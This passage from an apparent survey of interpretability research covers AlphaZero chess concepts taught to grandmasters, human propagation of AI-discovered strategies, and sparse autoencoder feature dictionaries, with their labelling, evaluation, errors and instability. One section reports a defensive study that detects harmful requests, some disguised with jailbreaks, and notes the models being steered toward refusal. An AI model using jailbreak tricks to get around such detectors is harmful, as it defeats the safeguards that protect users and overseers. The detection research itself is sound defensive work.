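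Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that players at this level already do so routinely. That is reasonable, but a strong player who has just worked out what sort of move counts as an answer might also jump from 0 to 5 out of 12. Outsiders cannot examine this further because the players' individual solutions are private and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

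### A bishop move and a missing description

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a white bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6.

In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black castles, which places the king behind the weakened pawns. After some exchanges in the centre, White lets Black capture the queen and gets a knight and a bishop in return. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points and those two pieces six, so players learn to avoid such trades. White gets no immediate checkmate either, and carries on developing pieces. White still stands better with the pawn on h6, but would be lost without it.

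In a second puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king several moves later. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and after seeing the solution called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The player's score on new puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Other comments from the players included "something new" and "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do."

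Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the two positions have in common. They say the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. Many good chess moves fit that description, so a reader could not use it to sort new positions. The researchers concede that their explanation may not fully capture the concept and that the exact connection between the examples is unclear.

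The researchers also compared the concept vector with vectors for concepts that already have names. It was positively related to those for gaining space and recapturing material. These relationships suggest roughly what the concept is about, much as "something to do with space" would, but they fall far short of defining it.

### Whether skill counts as expression

The concept vector serves as a name for a concept but does not describe it, and readers cannot use the attempted description to recognise new cases. The grandmasters' skill falls somewhere between naming the concept and describing it. If they learned the concept, they can use it when they play, but they cannot yet explain it to a colleague.

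Examples can still introduce a word, as when someone points at an insect and names it Charlie. The researchers could have given each set of puzzles an invented name. Such a name works as a general term only if people who learn it from the same examples go on to apply it to the same new positions. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so no two players could be compared in this way. They may have learned something that a shared word could name, or each may have picked up a habit of their own that happens to raise the score.

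Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a test that would help to settle this. They treat a machine concept as a property whose value for any input depends on the machine, such as whether a language model would rate a given reply as good. A person studies the concept, perhaps by talking with the model, and then predicts its value for new inputs. The test measures her understanding as the share of cases she gets right. Someone who has learned that the model favours flowery language should predict its ratings better than before. Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to a hypothetical "superhuman chess concept 23", where the person judges whether the concept is present on a new board.

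The grandmasters took a different kind of test, in which they had to find AlphaZero's move. A player can find the move without using the concept, or recognise the concept and then miscalculate. Kim and colleagues would use practical results, such as a player's rating, only when researchers cannot look up the right answer. The chess researchers could look it up, because the inequality that defines a concept can classify any position once AlphaZero has searched it. A stricter experiment would therefore mix positions that satisfy the inequality with equally difficult ones that do not, and ask several players who had studied the same concept to sort them.

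Good predictions would be strong evidence that a person had acquired the concept, even if she could not define it. Once named, the concept could be expressed in an extended language, but only among people who had worked through the examples. Kim and colleagues imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that discusses a concept under an invented name and designs puzzles based on the player's misunderstandings.

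### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

A larger experiment tested whether people can pass on a machine's discovery by demonstration alone, and it included the kind of comparison group that the chess study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a game on small networks of points joined by links. Each link added or subtracted points, and a player made ten moves. Always avoiding losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 opened up links worth 400 each, for a maximum of

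7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks and found the better strategy. From the second generation on, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that player's average score but not whether it was a machine. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network themselves. Players never saw one another's written explanations.

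In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in every later generation used it. The other 6 picked it up and then lost it. In the last generation, four generations after the machines, people in the populations that started with machines still scored an average of 229 points more than those in the all-human ones. Every network was new to the player at the start of a round, so copying a fixed sequence of moves would not have been enough. Both groups practised the same game and learned from earlier players, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

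Brinkmann and colleagues also asked the players to write down how they approached the game. In each later generation of the populations that started with machines, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned deliberately accepting losses. They had learned the strategy without being given a description, but ordinary English was enough to express it, since "take small losses early to reach bigger gains" is close to a complete description. The experiment shows that people can learn and pass on a strategy they would rarely discover, but not that they can learn one they cannot describe.

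In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complex for participants to learn from demonstrations and pass on. Schut and colleagues chose world-class grandmasters because they suspected that only people with the most advanced human knowledge of chess could learn AlphaZero's concepts. They note that other students may need to be taught differently.

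## Learned feature dictionaries and how their labels are tested

Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts one at a time, starting from pairs of lines of play in particular positions. A feature dictionary supplies thousands or millions of candidate concepts at once, and researchers don't have to say in advance what they are looking for. They usually make one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the activations of a larger network.

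The model's own neurons, whose values are the entries of an activation, would make a poor vocabulary because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated subjects. The standard explanation, given for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that networks represent more features than their activations have entries. An activation with 4,000 entries has too few to represent 100,000 features with one entry each, but each feature can have its own direction if only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If this explanation is right, every neuron contributes to many features, and no short phrase describes what a neuron does.

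### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries but represent three features: dogs at (1, 0), French at (0, 1) and contracts at (−0.6, −0.8). A passage about dogs might produce the activation (2, 0), and a contract might produce (−3, −4), which is five times the contract direction. The first entry changes for dogs and contracts, and the second changes for French and contracts. Someone who studied each entry separately would find two polysemantic neurons and miss the three features.

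A sparse autoencoder has two parts. In its simplest form, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) sets out, the encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

W_e and b_e are weights and offsets set by training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from f:

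x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is.

In the example, the encoder can measure the activation along each direction. For the contract, the values are −3 for dogs, −4 for French and (−0.6) × (−3) + (−0.8) × (−4) = 5 for contracts. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4), the original activation.

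Accurate rebuilding alone would not single out these features. The dog activation (2, 0) is 2 × dogs, but it is also 5 × dogs + 4 × French + 5 × contracts. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

Both ways of rebuilding (2, 0) are exact, so the first part is zero for each. The sum is 2 for the description with one feature and 14 for the other. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 1.4, so training favours the description with one feature. Other versions penalise the number of active features or keep only the largest few.

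The example also shows why features must rarely occur together. A contract for the sale of a dog might give 3 × dogs + 5 × contracts = (0, −4). The encoder's readings are then 0, −4 and 3.2, so the contract feature is active but the dog feature is not. In real dictionaries, the activations have far more dimensions, and only a small share of the features are active at once. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries with up to 262,000 features, fewer than 60 of which are active on any token.

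### From small models to widespread use

Barez and colleagues trace the method to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. Two groups, one at Anthropic, applied it to language models at about the same time in 2023. In a single-layer model, researchers found features for Arabic text and citations in scientific papers, among others. By mid-2024, researchers had scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into its answers. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Most of the tests below used these dictionaries.

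Opinion became more divided in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained that the team now preferred work it could check on current models to pursuing complete understanding. Other researchers kept finding uses for the dictionaries. Studies cited in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) use them to watermark generated text, find topics in collections of documents and keep a model's answers faithful to its sources. But nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this problem critical.

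### Where the labels come from

A trained dictionary contains only numbers, which give each feature a direction and a rule for computing how active it is. This is enough to name the feature in the sense used earlier, but a person or another model has to assign its meaning.

The labeller reads passages on which the feature is active and looks for what they have in common. Sometimes the shared subject is plain, even when no single word connects the passages. For example, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show a feature that is active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, including passages that call it the Eastern Roman Empire.

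Nobody can read the passages for millions of features, so Paulo and colleagues automated the labelling. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded when each feature was active. They gave a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages for each feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and prompted it to describe the pattern. One feature was active on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama's label for it included prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The researchers estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

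The label depends on which passages the labeller sees. In one dictionary with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens of text, so the labeller had no examples of them. Each passage was also only 32 tokens long, too short to reveal a feature that tracks something over several paragraphs. If the labeller sees only the passages on which a feature is most active, the label tends to be narrow and may not fit passages where the feature is less active. Passages from the whole range of activation produce broader labels, some too broad to be useful.

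### Predicting activity from a label

A good label should let a reader who has never seen the feature predict when it will be active. In simulation scoring, the earliest automated test of this, a model receives the label and a new passage and estimates how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 0 and the model predicts 0, 0, 8 and 2, the correlation is 0.97, because the prediction peaks on the right token. OpenAI researchers introduced this test in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, using GPT-4 to make the estimates.

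Simulation is expensive because the judge has to give a number for every token. Researchers usually apply it mainly to passages on which the feature is active, so it provides little evidence about whether the label wrongly fits other text. Paulo and colleagues proposed a cheaper test called detection, in which the judge sees the label and a mixture of passages and says which ones activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain words marked and says whether the feature is active on those words. With Llama as the judge, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features, while simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700.

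Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5 when half the passages activate the feature. The label "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95, while another feature's label, which covered nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore agreed with human judgement about as well as simulation did, though they need less compute.

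The scores also support using dictionary features instead of neurons. Feature labels scored significantly higher than neuron labels, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

### Precision and recall

A single score can hide what is wrong with a label. Suppose a feature fires (is active) on 100 passages, and its label fits 80 of them and 120 others. The label then fits 200 passages in total, which gives

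precision = 80 / 200 = 40%

recall = 80 / 100 = 80%

Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that make the feature fire. Recall is the share of passages making the feature fire that fit the label. A label with high recall but low precision covers most of the feature's cases but is too broad, such as "sport" for a feature that responds mostly to baseball. A label based only on the passages where the feature fires most strongly tends to be too narrow.

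A detection test could easily miss the low precision. Imagine that the 200 passages come from a collection of a million. If the test uses the 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 others chosen at random, the 120 passages that wrongly fit the label will almost never be among them. The judge will get 80 of the first group and all 100 of the second group right, for a score of

(80 + 100) / 200 = 0.90

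A label can therefore score 0.90 even when most of its predictions of activity are wrong. The score measures how well the label separates passages that activate the feature from ordinary text, but a precise description must also separate them from similar text.

### Harder cases and new data

In an adversarial test, the inactive passages are chosen to be confusing. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AxBench*, a set of tests for 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they had a model list related words with a second meaning, then write passages using that meaning. For baseball, such a passage might be about bats in a cave. The tests also included ordinary passages with and without the concept.

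When Wu and colleagues chose features by their published labels, the features reached an average AUC of 0.695, where 0.5 is chance. When they instead used a small set of examples to pick the feature that best tracked each concept, the AUC rose to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from the labels, since the dictionaries often contained a better feature for a concept than the one labelled with it. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

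A unit that seems to stand for one thing in one collection of text may seem to stand for something else in another, a problem Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) discuss in *Steering LLMs?*. Testing the unit's label on new passages from the first collection would not reveal this.

Another check is to run the whole procedure on something that should have no meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal evidence in interpretability, cites research in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure. In one study, researchers trained dictionaries on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a feature can track a word even there. A high label score is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

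The usual measure, the average label score over a whole dictionary, can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a hypothetical dictionary with 9,900 features that each respond to one pair of words, which makes them easy to label, and 100 uninterpretable features that do nearly all the rebuilding. Its average score would be close to perfect, yet most of the features active on any passage would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

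### Changing a feature to test its label

Prediction tests show when a feature is active but not what it does. To find out, researchers can set the feature to a chosen value and watch the output. Jørgensen and Hansen use the standard method, which changes f_j, the value of feature j, to α and leaves the rest of the activation alone. This comes to

new activation = x + (α − f_j) × d_j

where d_j is the feature's direction. In the toy example, setting French to 4 turns the dog activation (2, 0) into (2, 4). If the label is right, the model should now write about dogs in French.

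Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by the passages that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a Gemma model produce words associated with reputation. It is active in places where such a word is likely to come next, but those places have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore devised a score for interventions, in which a judge sees text the model generated with the feature turned up and text it generated normally. The score is the increase in the probability the judge gives to the label. They compared features only at equal strengths of intervention, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is trivially easy to describe.

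Labels based on effects scored higher with a trained dictionary than with a random one, and higher than randomly assigned labels. So this test passed the kind of control that prediction tests can fail. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features that seem meaningless have a clear effect on the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would also make better predictions about interventions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. For this they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

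F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the label with 40% precision and 80% recall, F1 is 0.53. Their version also adjusts for how common each tag is. They kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags and amplified each feature while a Gemma model answered unrelated requests. A judge then rated how well the tagged topic appeared in the answers. These features scored almost as well as asking the model to include the topic, while a random sample of features with their published labels scored much worse.

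The researchers had also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but removing this filter made little difference. Features selected only because they matched a topic in existing text usually caused the model to write about that topic. This is good evidence for these labels, but the researchers kept only the best matches for fairly simple topics, so it is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

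### How far an intervention reaches

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm the true label of a feature. Joshi and colleagues would accept a narrower conclusion, because they argue that a claim about a model should not go beyond the evidence for it. They sort that evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions.

The lowest level is association. If a label predicts when a feature is active, this does not show that the feature plays any part in the model's behaviour. The next level is intervention. If turning up a feature makes a model refuse more requests, a researcher can say that this change affects refusal on the kinds of prompts she tested. She cannot yet say that the feature is the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. The highest level concerns what would have happened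 in a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused one harmful request if the feature had been more active. Answering this requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

Suppose turning up a feature makes the model write about baseball, and a judge checks only for baseball. If the feature also makes the model write about summer or statistics, the test will not reveal it. A researcher could catch this by checking for other topics, but she has to think of them first. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only when somebody brings a magnet near them.

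They also point out that different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well, so a low loss does not show that a feature is one of the model's own units. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers may use loosely.

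One reply is that an explanation need only work for the task at hand. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is not enough to predict when the explanation will fail. This is a strong argument against saying that a feature *is* the model's concept of honesty. It matters less for naming, because a feature need not be unique to be named.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a closely related kind of dictionary to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A feature labelled "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it produces one token at a time, had planned the rhyme rather than looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote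 a different line that ended in "habit". They could also insert an unrelated word, and the model would write a line leading up to it.

The dictionary let researchers state, with evidence, that the model had picked a rhyme in advance and written the line to reach it. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, the intervention supports this claim for the poems tested. It does not show that the model always plans its rhymes, or that the "rabbit" feature is the only part of the network involved.

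All the words in this explanation are ordinary English, and somebody could have guessed it before feature dictionaries existed, but there was no way to find out which words applied to the model at that moment. Peng and colleagues make the same point about most discoveries with dictionaries. When they call a concept "unknown", they mean that the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to her question, though the concept may be familiar. Another example is a study that used dictionaries to find which properties of news headlines predict how many people click on them. One of the answers could be "surprise", which is a word people already understand.

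The labelling procedure is biased towards familiar concepts. If English has no short phrase for what a feature tracks, the labeller will probably produce a poor label that scores badly. A low score could also mean that the labeller missed a simple pattern or that the feature is a meaningless mixture, and the score does not distinguish between these cases. Paulo and colleagues treat low scores as a convenient way to filter out bad labels, but researchers may then discard some of the features most relevant to the question of new vocabulary.

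### Where simpler methods did better

A researcher who already has a word for the concept she wants usually does better without a dictionary. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model to write about it. They measured detection by AUC. For steering, a judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and a zero on any of these made the total zero.

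| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Feature chosen with examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Even a method that just counts words detected concepts about as well as the best feature. For steering, a light form of further training called LoRA scored 0.62, well above the features. Jørgensen and Hansen later used their better labels to bring feature steering close to LoRA on several forums, but it still did not match asking the model in words. They add that asking is a hard standard to beat because models are trained to follow requests. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model, useful for research but less so in a product.

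The Google DeepMind team tested dictionaries on detecting harmful requests, a task on which it expected them to do well. The requests included some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training examples. It compared this detector with a linear probe, which learns a weight for every entry of the activation from labelled examples.

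The linear probe was almost perfect even on new kinds of requests, with an AUC above 0.999. No single feature matched it, and combinations of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap for single features. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations, but the experiment could not distinguish between them. The dictionary may have missed the relevant features or lost some information when rebuilding the activations. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be combining many concepts into one that people find useful.

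In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Dictionaries sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

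Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a known concept, while dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. In the DeepMind study, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team used this finding to correct the data before training the probes that outperformed the dictionary.

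Researchers can also make such discoveries without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data by training a linear probe and reading the passages it scored highest. But a probe needs two sets of examples to compare, so someone must already suspect a difference worth looking for. The researchers who studied the couplet could see "rabbit" among the active features without first training a detector for it.

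## What feature dictionaries leave unexplained

A feature dictionary never rebuilds a large model's activations exactly. Each activation is the sum of its active features plus an error:

x = x̂ + error

The error is an unlabelled list of numbers as long as the activation. Researchers sometimes call it dark matter, after the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. The error can be large. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained "at least 65%" of the variance, so the error may have accounted for up to 35%.

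### Errors with a pattern

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the error by trying to predict it from the activation. They used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and made each prediction a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with fixed weights. On activations not used to fit the weights, these sums usually predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and they predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in its individual entries.

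Missing features would produce this pattern. In the earlier toy model, dogs are (1, 0), French is (0, 1) and contracts are (−0.6, −0.8). If the dictionary has no French feature, it reconstructs a French text about dogs, (2, 3), as (2, 0), so the error is (0, 3). For any mixture of dogs and French, the error consists of the activation's second entry, which a weighted sum can easily pick out.

A dictionary can also make errors with features it has. The contract for the sale of a dog had the activation (0, −4), and a dictionary with all three features detected only the contract, at a strength of 3.2. It returns (−1.92, −2.56), so the error is (1.92, −1.44). The same dictionary makes no error on dogs alone or contracts alone. A weighted sum that gives zero in both of those cases must also give zero for their combination, so it cannot predict this error.

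Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of a dictionary's error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank. With the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size in the middle layers and fell slightly in some others. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, even an enormous dictionary will leave some error.

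The researchers suspected that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. New dictionaries trained on each part of the error left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained. Features from the nonlinear part also got worse labels, but both differences are small. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better combination of the same number of features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's failure to find the best combination probably explains little of the nonlinear part.

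### Why a small error can matter

A feature dictionary can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still lose the information the model uses. Suppose an activation is (100, 1), the dictionary returns (100, 0), and the next layer reads only the second entry. The dictionary has lost about 0.01% of the activation's squared length, but that includes everything the next layer reads.

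Some real models come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large values that appear in a few entries of an activation and affect which tokens the model attends to. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

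unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this one direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

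Rare features are easy to miss for a similar reason. Missing a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the feature determines what the model does on that token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

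The harm a dictionary's errors do to a model's predictions depends on their direction as well as their size. Engels and colleagues describe Wes Gurnee's 2024 finding that replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. This gap disappeared in later experiments that replaced the random changes with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Models therefore seem to be more sensitive to dictionary errors than to random noise, but these errors are not uniquely harmful.

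### Larger dictionaries split and merge features

If larger dictionaries only added missing terms, an incomplete vocabulary could still be part of the right one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the error. Some features filled gaps. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar.

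Other features represented the same information in a different way. In earlier research, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

Features can also merge. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with only the "blue square" feature. Training rewards the second description because it uses fewer active features, although it adds no information.

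To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the directions in a first, which had 49,152 features. The second dictionary broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, where chance was 20%. But the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts are far from a complete definition of the features.

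Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a size that suits the task. Larger dictionaries also bring diminishing returns. The first doubling, from 768 features to 1,536, reduced the squared error by 18%, and the last, to 98,304, reduced it by 6%. However, many features recur in larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 73% of the features in one 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary compared.

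### Different random starts

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers. If the features belong to the network, those numbers should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their starting numbers. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In a dictionary with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a match.

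Small dictionaries are much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features was almost the same in every run.

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
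| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The models, training methods and matching rules differ, so size does not explain all of this variation. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among older dictionaries, which penalise the sum of the feature values, than among those that keep only the largest few values.

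Some features without a match are meaningful. One that appeared in only one run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. A researcher with only the other dictionary would have had no term for this pattern. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but does not list all the features a model "truly" uses.

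A larger study makes the instability look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features' labels also tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

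Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features as a group occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. They compare this to choosing different axes for the same space, much as two maps of a town can use different grids. To test this, they made artificial activations in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries found the other 80 reliably, but divided up the plane differently from run to run. This shows that features can be unstable because each run chooses different axes, though that may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

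Delisle and Tan seem to contradict this study. For GPT-2, they ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The dominant direction caused this mismatch. A dictionary can rebuild (10, 0) with one feature pointing along (1, 0), or with 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6), whose second entries cancel. Other pairs work equally well, so each run may learn a different one. Removing either feature in this pair leaves (5, ±3.75), and the new second entry can greatly harm the predictions, which makes the removed feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, at least 73% of the top 50 features in every affected model had a match in another run. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share was only 44–68%.

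Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. Researchers can also use several runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Plausible labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained dictionaries on their activations, and compared the label scores with those for the trained models. The scores overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, and differed more for small models.

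Many of the random networks' labels were accurate. One feature was active on the word "papers", and its label described written documents such as academic papers. Another was active on "small", and its label mentioned adjectives of size. Such features can track words because even a random network gives each token a consistent pattern of numbers. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency mattered: when they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, label scores fell almost to chance.

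Heap and colleagues found a difference between the features of random and trained networks that the average label score did not show, and they do not conclude that dictionaries find nothing in trained models. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features still had good labels.

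When Gerasimov and colleagues repeatedly trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still scored well, but the large group of features that recur across training runs disappeared. Recurrence therefore provides evidence that labels alone cannot provide.

The opposite control keeps the trained network and makes part of the dictionary random. In one version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* allowed each feature's direction to move only about 37 degrees from a random starting point. Dictionaries with restrictions like this scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and making targeted edits. The rest of the dictionary could still learn, and it had 73,728 directions to choose from, so these dictionaries were only partly random. But the result suggests that standard tests provide little evidence about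 whether the directions are right.

Learned directions matter more in some other networks. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to two networks that summarise satellite data. With 16 active features, learned directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained in one network, compared with 22% for directions that were not learned. In the other, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

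### Days of the week in a circle

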